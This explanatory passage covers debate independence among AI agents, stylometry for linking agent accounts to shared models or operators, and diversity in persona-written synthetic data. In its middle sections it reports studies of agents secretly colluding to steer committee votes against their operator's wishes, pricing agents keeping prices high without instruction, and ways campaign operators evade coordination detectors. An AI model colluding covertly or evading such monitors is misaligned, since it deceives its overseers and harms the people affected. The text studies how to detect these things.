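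In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found less support for mixing models. They tested three debate methods with teams of three drawn from a pool of small open models. The figures are average percentages of correct answers on three text-only tests.

| Debate method | Worst one-model team | Mixed team | Best one-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents share and revise answers | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
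| One agent must oppose another | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| Agents use different reasoning methods | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that mixing models brings no substantial gain. But a mixed team that comes close to the best model is still useful, because an operator often doesn't know in advance which model will do best on a new task. The mixed team may have matched the best one-model team because its members' different errors made up for the weaker models, or because the strongest member persuaded the others. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

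In one comparison, Ferreira and colleagues controlled for model quality by testing the same models with and without debate. Eighty teams of three different models debated for three rounds and were right 88.4% of the time. When the same models instead gave nine separate answers, the same number as in the debates, and took a majority vote, they were right 89.4% of the time. Among the mixed teams, accuracy depended more on the members' ability than on their variety.

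Yet when most of the agents were wrong in the first round, mixed teams corrected the result 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams on one model. This would be expected if agents on different models share fewer mistakes, but it could also happen because a strong model often corrected two weak ones, so it doesn't give a value for ρ.

Agreement between different models can be informative if they reach it separately. In Niu and Zhang's system, three models answered first and debated only if they disagreed too much. They were right on 91% to 99% of the questions that needed no debate, depending on the test, and on 60% to 74% of the others. This difference doesn't show how much using different models helped, because easy questions produce both agreement and correct answers, and there is no matching figure for three copies of one model.

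### How discussion reduces independence

Agents that start with independent answers can lose their independence as they talk, because they may adopt one another's conclusions as well as phrasing. To measure how much of a group's convergence comes from this, an experimenter needs to know how the same agents would have changed on their own.

Fadel and colleagues made that comparison. Each of their groups had 25 agents, all running on the same one of three small open models, and discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or a country's political direction for ten rounds. Prompts gave the agents opinions spread evenly across both sides. For every setting, they also ran the agents alone, so that each saw only its own earlier text. The solo and group runs started from identical first-round replies. A separate model rated each agent's position from its text on a scale from −1 to 1.

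The variance of the agents' positions started at 0.573 on average. After ten rounds it had fallen to 0.324 for the solo agents and 0.113 for the groups, so just over half of the groups' average drop would have happened without any interaction. The groups ended with less variance than the matching solo agents in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent that still held a position ended on the same side, even though the questions had no correct answer.

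Almost all of the solo loss in variance came between the first and second rounds. Only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion, so the instructions may explain some of the drop. The instructions certainly caused the high starting variance, since a single model wrote both sides because the prompts told it to. Agents can therefore disagree without being independent. A Prosecutor and a Poet told to disagree will do so, whatever the model would conclude about the tax on its own.

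Copies of one model can also abandon correct answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten copies of a small model discuss hard mathematics and science questions. In the most extreme setting, agents adopted the majority's answer 85.5% of the time, and conformity was already high when each agent saw only two others. On up to 32.3% of problems, the team's final vote was wrong even though at least one agent had given the correct answer. Agents that reconsidered their answers alone were at least as accurate overall as agents that debated, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

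Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65 to agents reinforcing one another's false assumptions. In another 17, a correct answer came up, but the method for choosing the final answer did not select it. An observer who saw only the final agreement could mistake either kind of failure for independent confirmation by several agents.

Using different models doesn't prevent convergence. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents from five model families on inventing scientific ideas and solving practical problems with everyday objects. The researchers ran each task several times and measured the variety of the final texts with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct texts there are. For five texts, the score ranges from 1 if all are identical to 5 if all are completely different.

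| Team and task | Without debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Five model families, scientific ideas | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| Five model families, practical problems | 2.89 | 2.63 |
| Qwen3-8B only, scientific ideas | 2.58 | 2.47 |
| Qwen3-8B only, practical problems | 1.52 | 1.48 |

Debate reduced variety in all four comparisons, but the mixed team had more variety after debating than the Qwen team had before. Some of that advantage may come from the final selection, since choosing a text by Llama in one run and by Gemma in the next would raise the variety score. In a separate test on one model, agents with professions such as economist and lawyer started with more varied texts than agents without personas, but lost variety at about the same rate. The debates improved quality, raising the mixed team's average score for scientific ideas from 79.2 to 85.6 out of 100. An operator may reasonably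 accept less variety for better ideas, but should not count the agents' agreement as independent support.

### An audit of the debaters

Style can suggest that agents on a panel share a model, and their answers can show how much this matters. An auditor who can question the agents could combine both kinds of evidence as follows.

1. Find out which model each agent runs on. The operator's records are the best evidence. Without them, the auditor can run a style test.
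2. Question each agent separately, under its persona and before the debate, using several hundred questions with known answers. For the sugar panel, these could cover the results of past taxes, the sugar content of foods and the effect of prices on demand.
3. Calculate ρ for every pair and the effective number of voters from the average. Record the particular wrong answers too, because two agents that choose different wrong options don't reinforce each other in a vote.
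4. Give the same personas and questions to other models. Hard questions defeat most agents, so even pairs on different models will usually have a positive ρ. The extra correlation between agents on one model is the cost of sharing it.
5. Repeat the questions without the personas but with the same factual information, as Zhang and colleagues did with fictional characters. If few answers change, the personas contribute little to the panel's independence.
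6. Let the agents debate one set of questions, and have them reconsider the same questions alone. Calculate ρ after each. The difference estimates how much dependence the discussion adds.

Each shared mistake changes ρ more when there are fewer questions. If two agents each miss 15 of 50 questions, one more shared mistake raises ρ by almost 0.1, compared with about 0.01 if they each miss 150 of 500.

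| Style | Error correlation | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Match | High | The agents count as few voters, and a shared model is a likely reason |
| Match | Low | The agents probably share a model but often fail on different questions |
| No match | High | The agents share errors despite apparently different models, perhaps because of similar training data |
| No match | Low | Their separate agreement is good evidence on questions of this kind |

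If style and answers lead to different conclusions, the answers should determine how many voters the panel counts as. The style result is still a useful warning, because two agents on one model may share a weakness that the test questions used to estimate ρ didn't reveal. If the auditor has only a transcript, a style match can justify doubt about the panel's agreement, but it can't provide a value for ρ.

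For questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a sugar tax is fair, the auditor can give the agents many similar proposals and check whether their recommendations rise and fall together. High correlation would show that the agents apply similar standards, whether mistaken or sensible. Five recommendations would then contain less separate judgement than they seem to.

The timing of the vote is easier to change than the choice of models. In the experiment by Fadel and colleagues, 62% to 69% of the groups' total loss of variance had occurred by the second round. Three prompting strategies, including one that hid names and balanced the arguments on each side, mostly delayed the loss by about one round at best. An operator who wants independent verdicts should therefore record them before the agents read each other's answers, and treat later agreement as the result of discussion.

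### Judging without names

Operators sometimes hide the debaters' names so that a judge will consider only the arguments. A recognisable style can still reveal the model behind a debater, as Dietrich's classifier identified the models behind unnamed political analyses almost perfectly. A judge that runs on the same model as one debater might also favour familiar prose without working out who wrote it. However, Dietrich tested a trained classifier and did not measure whether recognising a model changes a judge's verdict.

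An operator can test whether style biases the judge by having a separate model rewrite all the speeches in one plain style and asking the judge to score both versions. If a debater loses its lead after the rewrite, style may have influenced the original verdict, but the operator also has to check that the rewrite preserved the arguments. Any test that uses style to detect whether the debaters share a model should still use the original speeches.

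## Judging whether accounts or agents share a controller

Suppose several accounts on a forum for AI agents begin to attack the sugar tax, each with its own name and manner, and a style test matches two of them. The match is evidence that the two accounts use the same model, but it doesn't establish that one lobbyist runs both or that the agents are secretly working together.

### Posing as many, and colluding

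In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent ones. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of an agent that registers four identities and uses three of them to vouch for the fourth. Anyone who checks the fourth identity's reputation sees what look like three satisfied partners, though the same agent controls all four identities.

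Collusion involves separate agents that coordinate when they shouldn't. Reid and colleagues apply the term to agents with different owners. The agents may discuss their strategy openly, adapt to each other's actions without discussion, or hide signals in ordinary messages. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) studies secret collusion, in which some agents in a group pursue an outcome their operator never approved and conceal it. In that case, the colluding agents may all have the same operator, whom they deceive.

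Colluding agents don't need to share a model. Two supermarkets' pricing agents could run on different models and both keep soft drinks expensive, because each has learned that the other matches every price cut. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which pricing agents reached prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude.

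If both supermarkets rented the same model, their prices might move together even if their agents weren't colluding. Reid and colleagues warn that many agents can make the same decision at the same time because they react to the same signals. Matching styles and matching prices could therefore look like a cartel when there is none.

Within a single group, style can't pick out the colluders either. In Mohsin and Rahman's simulated committees, every agent has the same system prompt. Some then receive a private instruction to steer the vote towards an option that the evidence doesn't support, and in some runs they refuse. A test that correctly attributed all the agents' messages to one model wouldn't show which of them were colluding. Reading the arguments often fails too, because in 57% of attempts no colluder spoke up for the chosen option before the vote. Researchers have also tried to detect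 collusion from models' internal activations, but Mohsin and Rahman found that such detectors mostly respond to the instruction to collude, not the decision to follow it.

### Who owns the agents on Moltbook

Reid and colleagues mention Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, as a place where people may have fabricated identities on a large scale. They report that security researchers could trace its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human principals, the people on whose authority the agents act. The figures come from *Hacking Moltbook*, in which the security company Wiz describes finding a database that anyone could read and alter. Each owner had an average of 88 agents. The site didn't limit how many agents a person could register and had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI.

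That average is not very informative about a typical owner. Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had told his own AI agent to register a million users, according to Fortune (2026). If the 1.5 million includes those users, the average for everyone else is about 29.

*Form Without Function* (2026), by contrast, concludes that there were no bot farms, because 99.99% of the 106,916 X accounts linked to Moltbook agents had exactly one agent. But this count leaves out agents without a linked X account, and one person can have several X accounts. The Decoder reports that researchers who set up multiple Moltbook accounts found the site's limit of one agent per person trivial to bypass.

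An investigator needs to know how concentrated ownership is, which the average number of agents per owner doesn't show. If 17,000 people owned 88 agents each, about one in 17,000 random pairs of agents would share an owner. If one person owned a million of the 1.5 million agents, at least 44% of pairs would. The investigator also needs to know the concentration among agents that post, since many registered agents may never write anything.

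### What a shared model is worth as evidence

The two accounts that attack the sugar tax might run on a very popular model. Suppose that 40% of unrelated agents on the forum use it, that a perfect test identifies it behind both accounts, and that an operator always uses one model for all its agents. The likelihood ratio for a common operator is then

LR = P(same model | same operator) / P(same model | different operators) = 1 / 0.4 = 2.5.

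If the investigator initially put the chance of a common operator at 1%, then among 10,000 such pairs, 100 would share an operator and all 100 would match. Of the other 9,900 pairs, 3,960 would also match. The probability of a common operator after a match is therefore 100 / 4,060, or about 2.5%.

A less accurate test does almost as well. The imaginary test used earlier to explain base rates, which detected 80% of same-model pairs and wrongly matched 5% of the others, had a likelihood ratio of 16 for a shared model. For a shared operator, its ratio is

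0.80 / (0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.80 / 0.35 ≈ 2.3.

Better stylometry could therefore raise the ratio only from 2.3 to 2.5, the limit set by the model's popularity. That limit is lower when operators mix models. If only 60% of pairs with a common operator shared a model, even a perfect test would have a ratio of 1.5.

A match on a rare model is much stronger evidence. If only 2% of unrelated agents used the model, the likelihood ratio would be 50, and a match would raise the 1% prior to about 34%. But investigators seldom know how common each model is on a platform. *Form Without Function* found that only 1.5% of agents named their model, and that 89% of these agents named Claude. They may not be typical, and Claude is a family of models. If 89% of all agents on the site did use Claude, and the test couldn't tell one Claude model from another, the likelihood ratio for a match on Claude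 would be only about 1.1.

### Shared instructions and rare habits

Operators choose from a fairly short list of models, but they can write whatever instructions they like. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), the files Moltbook owners write for their agents include posting rules. An owner who reuses part of a file may give two otherwise different characters the same odd rule, such as closing every post with a question about farm subsidies.

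Suppose one in 1,000 unrelated agents has this habit, but if one of an operator's agents has it, each of the others has a 50% chance of having it too. When two agents both have the habit, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, which would raise a 1% prior probability that they share an operator to about 83%. A program that recognises shared system prompts, as White and colleagues' did, is therefore more useful for identifying a shared operator than one that recognises models.

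The investigator has to show that a shared writing habit is rare among comparable agents. The habit may be rare on the platform as a whole but common among agents that use a particular model. In that case, the investigator can't multiply the likelihood ratios for the shared model and the shared habit, because the two aren't independent evidence.

Agents may also share a phrase because it was in the platform's instructions. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that 17.2% of early content referred to an agent's owner in terms such as "my human". Moltbook had given agents a file that used the phrase and suggested they share something they had helped their human with, so two agents may both write "my human" without having the same controller.

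Identical text raises the same problem. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that one message for creating a cryptocurrency token appeared 2,411 times under 136 agent names, and attributes all of these posts to a single operation. That may be right, but the study had no ownership records, and different owners could have copied the message from a public guide. Li cites an earlier analysis which found that about a third of all messages on Moltbook duplicated viral templates.

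### Measuring how well detectors find campaigns

Researchers can't tell how often a detector is right unless they know which accounts belong to a campaign, and platforms rarely provide this information. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) solved this by having a Qwen model write campaigns and inserting them into a copy of real Telegram data. They had collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels that covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran.

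Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. Every channel imitated the writing style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts that promoted a fictional claim. Depending on the campaign, the channels copied the claim word for word, paraphrased it, wrote half the posts in Russian, or restated the claim in the styles they were imitating. The table gives each detector's AUC for separating campaign channels from real ones.

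| What the detector compares | Easier campaigns | Harder campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 if channels copy | 0.36–0.53 if they paraphrase |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 if they post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 if they spread posts over six hours |
| Words and word pairs | 0.86–0.93 for paraphrases with distinctive names | 0.63 with only five channels |
| Meaning | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one post a day and a vague claim |

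A detector for shared links also worked perfectly when the posts contained the same link and was uninformative when they didn't. An operator with a language model can therefore defeat three of the five detectors by rewording the posts, publishing them at different times and leaving out links.

The comparison of meaning found every campaign with four posts a day, even when each channel used its own voice. For the quieter campaigns, its AUC is still high but misleading, because most of the channels it ranked as most suspicious were innocent. On average, only one of the top ten belonged to the campaign when the channels paraphrased, and 0.3 when they used their own voices.

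This detector relies on what channels say, not on their style, so it would link different people who promoted the same claim and miss two accounts run by one operator if they wrote about different things. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test whether stylometry could group the campaign channels by their shared model. They found that a classifier using character sequences could separate Qwen's simulated posts from real posts by the same channels, with an AUC of 0.96. Style may therefore help to find machine-written accounts among human ones, but that is less useful on a site for AI agents, where almost every account is machine-written.

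A second experiment came closer to such a site. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which Qwen also wrote the posts of 100 ordinary channels, then added campaigns to it. The AUC of the meaning-based detector fell to between 0.57 and 0.61, and the other detectors did at most slightly better. One reason was that the campaign channels published about 45 cover posts a day instead of ten. The larger reason was that the ordinary channels already resembled a campaign. With no campaign present, their median coordination score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the real channels. Independent agents that run on one model and react to the same news can evidently look coordinated.

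The detector also made errors when the campaign persuaded ordinary channels. In runs where some of these channels could see the campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 of them restated its claims within a day, and the detector flagged many of these as campaign members. In runs where they couldn't see the posts, none restated the claims. On the sugar forum, an agent convinced by the lobbyist's argument could look like one of the lobbyist's own agents.

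### Timing, account records and actions

Timing can link accounts even when their text does not seem to, as with the busiest accounts on Moltbook. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the early data, nearly all on 5 February 2026. On the 877 posts where more than one of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that a single operator ran all four with a script.

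Quick replies are common on Moltbook, so they are not enough to show that accounts share a controller. Zhang and colleagues found that the median post received its first comment after 16 seconds, and unrelated programs that watch for new posts will often reply close together. But the four accounts replied an average of about 12 minutes after a post appeared, which makes the gaps of a few seconds between their replies harder to explain as separate quick reactions.

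Li also compared embeddings of the comments and found that the text seemed to conflict with the timing. Comments by one of these accounts were unusually varied, with an average similarity of 0.157, compared with 0.258 for other accounts. Li considers this evidence against a single operator, or a sign that the operator varied the prompts.

The same figures also fit one program posting under four names. Comments from different accounts in the group had an average similarity of 0.160, about the same as comments from the same account. With four separate authors, each author's comments would normally resemble one another more than they resembled the others' comments. To test this, an analyst would also need the average similarity between unrelated accounts, which Li doesn't report. Another clue is that three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data came from accounts in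 this group, and all three had titles about awakening or autonomy.

Timing can also produce false links. Many Moltbook agents use software that wakes them every few hours, so agents with the same default schedule may be active at the same time. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) count a set of agents as coordinated if enough of them act on the same post within a short period. They stress that this need not be malicious and that nobody has confirmed their labels. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as duplicate text, overlapping activity or numbered names, in 13.7% of 27,269 agents. Without ownership records, it is unclear how many of those agents share an owner.

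Different kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so an investigator can learn more by combining them.

| Evidence | What it can link | Innocent explanation | How an operator can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Agents on the same or related models | The model is popular | Use several models |
| Traces of a prompt | Agents that one person configured | A public template or platform instructions | Write separate prompts |
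| Timing | Accounts that one script runs | Default schedules or a reaction to the same event | Stagger the posts |
| Account records | Accounts with the same owner, payment details or login | A shared office or service provider | Register under different identities |
| Votes, trades and messages | Agents that act together | Shared information or aims | Act through intermediaries |

Account records are usually the most direct evidence of a common operator, but outsiders can rarely see them. For collusion, records of actions matter most. A rule based only on votes identified the collusion in Mohsin and Rahman's committees almost perfectly (AUC 0.990), but only after the vote, too late to prevent the outcome. The rule also required knowing which option the colluders wanted, which a real investigator may not know.

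Combining signals doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), Antonakaki and Ioannidis combined vocabulary, timing, repeated phrases and similarity of meaning into one score for Telegram channels. The Russian-language channel Rybar ranked first on similarity of meaning but last overall, partly because it shared almost no phrases with English-language channels. The researchers conclude that no single signal is sufficient, but they didn't know which channels were coordinated, so they couldn't test whether the combined score was more accurate than its parts.

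### Acting on a style match

An investigator may conclude from a style match alone that two agents probably run on the same model or closely related ones, if the test has worked on known models under similar conditions. The match can justify requesting account records or looking more closely at the agents' timing. It supports a common operator only to the extent that the model is rare on that platform, and it is not evidence that the agents agreed on anything. A failure to match doesn't rule out a shared controller.

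Treating every match as proof would do a lot of harm. In the example with the popular model, an investigator who accused every matching pair would accuse 3,960 pairs wrongly and 100 correctly, or roughly 40 false accusations for each correct one. An innocent owner could lose an account, along with its reputation and customers. A company could face a cartel investigation because it rented the same model as a competitor.

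The errors may also fall mainly on certain groups. When set to catch 80% of the channels in the quietest *TeleTwin* campaign, the meaning-based detector wrongly flagged 16.6% of the real channels. It flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran and 30% of those the researchers class as alternative geopolitics, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels in the groups with the most errors tended to relay the same sources or repeat each other.

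A style test could be similarly unfair to people who use the same popular model to translate or polish their posts. Before accusing anyone, an investigator should separately measure the false-alarm rate among these people and let the accounts' owners show how they produced the text.

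## Judging whether persona-written data is diverse

A developer who has one model write text under thousands of personas already knows that the text has a single source, but still needs to find out whether it is varied enough for its purpose. The developer can partly assess this by measuring style to estimate how many of the personas write distinctively.

### Why developers write data through personas

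If a developer asks a model 10,000 times for a mathematics problem, many of the problems will be similar. Asking for a problem that a nurse, a roofer or a chess coach might pose varies the requests. PersonaHub, a 2024 project, generated a billion short character descriptions for this purpose.

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of one million American personas that the chip company NVIDIA based on census data on age, education and place. A language model that invented people without these statistics failed to reproduce even the distribution of ages. The Japanese company NTT DATA used a similar set to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and training on them raised a model's accuracy from 15.3% to 79.3%. These figures don't separate the effect of the personas from the effect of having more legal text.

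Researchers also have personas answer surveys in place of people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces these "silicon samples" to a 2023 study in which personas with demographic details reproduced overall patterns in US political surveys. Later studies found that simulated respondents vary less than real ones and turn groups into caricatures, according to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026).

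A shared voice is a problem for training data because real users write in many ways. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used models to rewrite the questions of three tests in the styles of 1,200 personas, keeping the content the same. A single model's change in performance varied by 15% to 80% across groups of personas, and most of the persona styles lowered performance compared with standard English. A model trained only on tidy questions could also do worse when users write in other styles.

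In a survey, simulated respondents with similar opinions are a bigger problem than ones with similar writing styles. By the formula used earlier for debaters, 1,000 simulated respondents whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

### What personas add to the wording

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan began *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (2025) by comparing two collections of instructions that models wrote for personas with two that people wrote. The persona-based instructions were less diverse on all five measures. One measure was how much a compression program could shrink the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. The program reduced the persona-based collections by factors of 2.84 and 3.20, and the human ones by 2.58 and 2.47. The tasks were not matched across the collections,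 so differences in the tasks may explain part of the gap.

In a second experiment, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 answered the same 100 creative-writing prompts without a persona, under 100 detailed personas from PersonaHub, and under shortened versions of those personas. For example, a PR manager who knew about press releases for influencers was shortened to "a PR manager". The researchers scored the persona answers by pairing each prompt with a random persona, and averaged the results over 100 rounds of random pairing, or three for the slowest of the five measures.

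The table gives compression factors for words and part-of-speech tags. Lower numbers mean less repetition. In these runs, the prompt limited each answer to about the length of a human answer to the same prompt. The human answers scored 2.51 for words and 4.91 for tags.

| Persona | Llama, words | Llama, tags | DeepSeek, words | DeepSeek, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.57 | 5.16 | 2.29 | 4.95 |
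| Short | 2.51 | 5.06 | 2.24 | 4.78 |
| Detailed | 2.51 | 5.04 | 2.20 | 4.71 |

Personas made the text slightly less repetitive, but making them more detailed had almost no further effect. For Llama, limiting the length reduced repetition more than adding a persona did, partly because short texts have less room for it. Personas did not improve either model's score on the one measure designed to capture meaning.

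Even without a persona, DeepSeek's answers had less repetitive wording than the human ones, though slightly more repetitive grammar. The study is good evidence about repetition, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's answers contained more distinct voices than the human ones. Its measures treat all the answers as one pool of text, so they can't distinguish one writer with a large vocabulary from many writers with smaller ones.

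Other experiments also found that text is more diverse with personas than without them. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), personas increased the variety of words in simulated harmful comments for every model tested, although GPT-4o's increase was partly due to its often refusing to write without one. In *PersonaHate* (2026), more dissimilar personas tended to produce more dissimilar text (rank correlation 0.61), but the text may have differed more in content than in style.

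The kind of detail in a persona may matter more than the amount. Truong and colleagues got more variation by adding age, education, native language or gender to their personas than by adding more personas. A person's native language affects how they write, whereas a PR manager's speciality mostly affects what they write about. Explicit style rules, like those given to the simulated customers described earlier, have an even stronger effect on how a persona writes.

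### Questionnaire answers from 1,144 personas

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a population of personas varies the way a human population does. They built 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, such as age, occupation, politics and personality. Eight models, most of them fairly small, completed a personality questionnaire as each persona, rating 44 statements from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 2,058 Americans.

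Each completed questionnaire is a point in a 44-dimensional space. The researchers compared the simulated points with the human ones in three ways.

- **Coverage** is the share of the human range that the personas reach. The program draws a sphere around each human point, just large enough to reach a set number of that person's nearest neighbours, and counts the spheres that contain at least one persona.
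- **Uniformity** measures clumping. It compares the distance from random places in the space to the nearest persona with the distance from one persona to the next. A random scatter scores about 0.5, tight clumps score close to 1, and a regular grid scores close to 0.
- **Complexity** estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in. If points lie along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a flat surface the number quadruples, and with more dimensions it grows faster still.

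| Respondents | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

None of the eight models matched the humans on all three measures. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama fine-tuned on fictional characters, gave the middle answer 83.7% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers varied in many directions but were mostly unlike any human's, so it would have looked like the best model if judged on complexity alone.

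The gap remained when Xiao and colleagues increased the sample from 50 to 1,100 personas. Coverage and complexity rose only slightly, and the clumping got worse. They ran this test only on the questionnaire, so it doesn't show whether more personas would add new writing styles.

The design exaggerates the gap because it compares the human participants with themselves, which makes their coverage 1.00 by definition. A new sample of 1,144 similar people would miss some of the spheres, about 11% if each sphere reached the fifth-nearest neighbour. Qwen3-4B's 0.80 looks better by that standard, but the correction is too small to explain the much lower scores.

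Each persona also had a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait, so a model that followed its instructions closely would tend to produce clusters of answers. For every such model, the average gap between "high" and "low" personas was more than six standard deviations, and psychologists call a gap of two "huge". But Qwen3-32B's answers also split into separate clusters when it received the profiles of the 2,058 real participants, so the invented personas are not the only cause.

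The results also changed with the task. When the personas rated 131 moral dilemmas, CoSER-Llama-8B gave the widest range of ratings of any model. All 1,144 of Qwen3-4B's personas gave the same rating on 17 of the dilemmas. A persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's ratings. However, the prompt had told the personas to judge as impartial observers, which may have reduced their differences.

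### The same personas in free text

Ratings from 1 to 5 have no writing style, so only the study's third task is evidence about voice. In that task, each persona introduced itself three times in its own words. Xiao and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in seven features, including hedging, first-person pronouns and length, that depended on which persona was speaking. In the earlier notation for model and persona effects, this share is (P + C) / (P + C + N).

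The share was 51% for Qwen3-4B, 17% for MiniMax-M2-Her and between 22% and 41% for the others. So two introductions by the same MiniMax persona differed almost as much as two by different personas.

A model can keep its personas consistent and still repeat itself. Qwen3-4B had the most consistent personas but also the most repetitive openings (57% of its opening sentences were unique). MiniMax-M2-Her had the least consistent personas and the most varied openings (96% unique). Ranking the models by how many different sentences they wrote would have put MiniMax first, although much of its variety was random and did not give the personas separate voices.

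The introductions also left out parts of the personas. On average, 89% mentioned the persona's gender and 86% its country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. The program searched for keywords, so it would have missed social class when an introduction conveyed it through the persona's job or neighbourhood.

There were no human introductions to compare with, so these results can't show that the personas had fewer voices than real people would. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) did compare models with people, though without personas. It used about 800 essays by people and about 800 by language models on the same topics, and calculated the Vendi Score, which estimates the number of distinct texts and was used earlier for debates. The score for meaning was 89.0 for the human essays and 83.8 for the models' essays, while the score for style was 3.3 for the human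 essays and 1.57 for the models'. The models' essays were nearly as varied in meaning as the human essays but much less varied in style, and personas would have to make up that difference.

### The dispute over homogeneity

Dividing the personas among several models could also add variety, but not much if the models all write similar things, as Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, collected 50 answers to each from every model, and compared the answers using general text embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

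Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, some vocabulary and usually a format. They therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one describing time as a river and another describing it as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of same-request pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

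Some homogeneity therefore remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. The true amount is uncertain because neither study had human answers to the same requests. The fairer baseline is also model-written, so comparing against it can't detect a style that all the models share.

The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a version of *Artificial Hivemind* that called for solving the problem in training, and object that changing the prompt raises measured diversity. Another version of the paper treats training as one part of a broader approach. It also says that the unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

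Mixing models may add more variety in style than in ideas. Models' styles differ enough that classifiers can usually identify which model wrote a text. But when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Models also differ in how much they can vary their own style. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to produce a wider range of styles than the other four models.

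### Varied wording, repeated ideas

In one prompt, Schaeffer and colleagues gave the model the persona of a poet known for startling images. Across 12 topics, this raised the effective number of dimensions along which the pooled answers varied, from 43.7 to 120.2. But when a language model labelled the main idea of each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be chance. The labeller also failed to classify about twice as many answers with the persona as without it, so it may have missed some new ideas.

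A thousand personas could differ in voice and still all make the model's usual recommendation, like the debaters on the sugar panel. Their writing would still score higher on measures of vocabulary diversity, and its general embeddings would be more spread out because they partly reflect style.

Answers that each cover more themes can still be more alike. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined written answers to a survey about drones, some of which participants had probably taken from a language model. The suspected AI answers mentioned a median of four themes, and the human answers one. Yet the suspected AI answers were more similar to each other in wording and in their embeddings, with an average embedding similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the human answers. They were also longer, which may explain part of both differences.

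### An audit of persona-written data

A developer can check a collection as follows.

1. Decide what kind of diversity the data need. A simulated survey should match the distribution of a real population. Training data may need to include rare kinds of people more often than they occur, which is the aim of *Persona Generators* (2026), a method for covering as many combinations of traits and opinions as possible.
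2. Collect text on the same tasks from four sources: the model with its personas, the same model without them, the same personas spread over several models, and people. Use equal numbers of writers and equal amounts of text.
3. Check that people really wrote the human text. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, 8% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific seemed to have used a language model, compared with 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Schaeffer and colleagues gave up on a small human baseline because they suspected that models had written most of it.
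4. Measure style with features that depend little on the subject, and compare texts from different tasks.
5. Measure content by labelling the main idea or proposal in each text. People should check a sample of the labels, and any model that helps should not be the one that wrote the data, because the two could share blind spots.
6. Measure opinion with closed questions. Compare the spread of the answers with the human spread, and also check how answers to different questions go together. Simulated respondents can be too consistent, for example by holding every view that fits their politics.
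7. Repeat the measurements after any filtering. Greco and colleagues warn that quality filters can remove rare cases and dialects, so a balanced collection may become lopsided.

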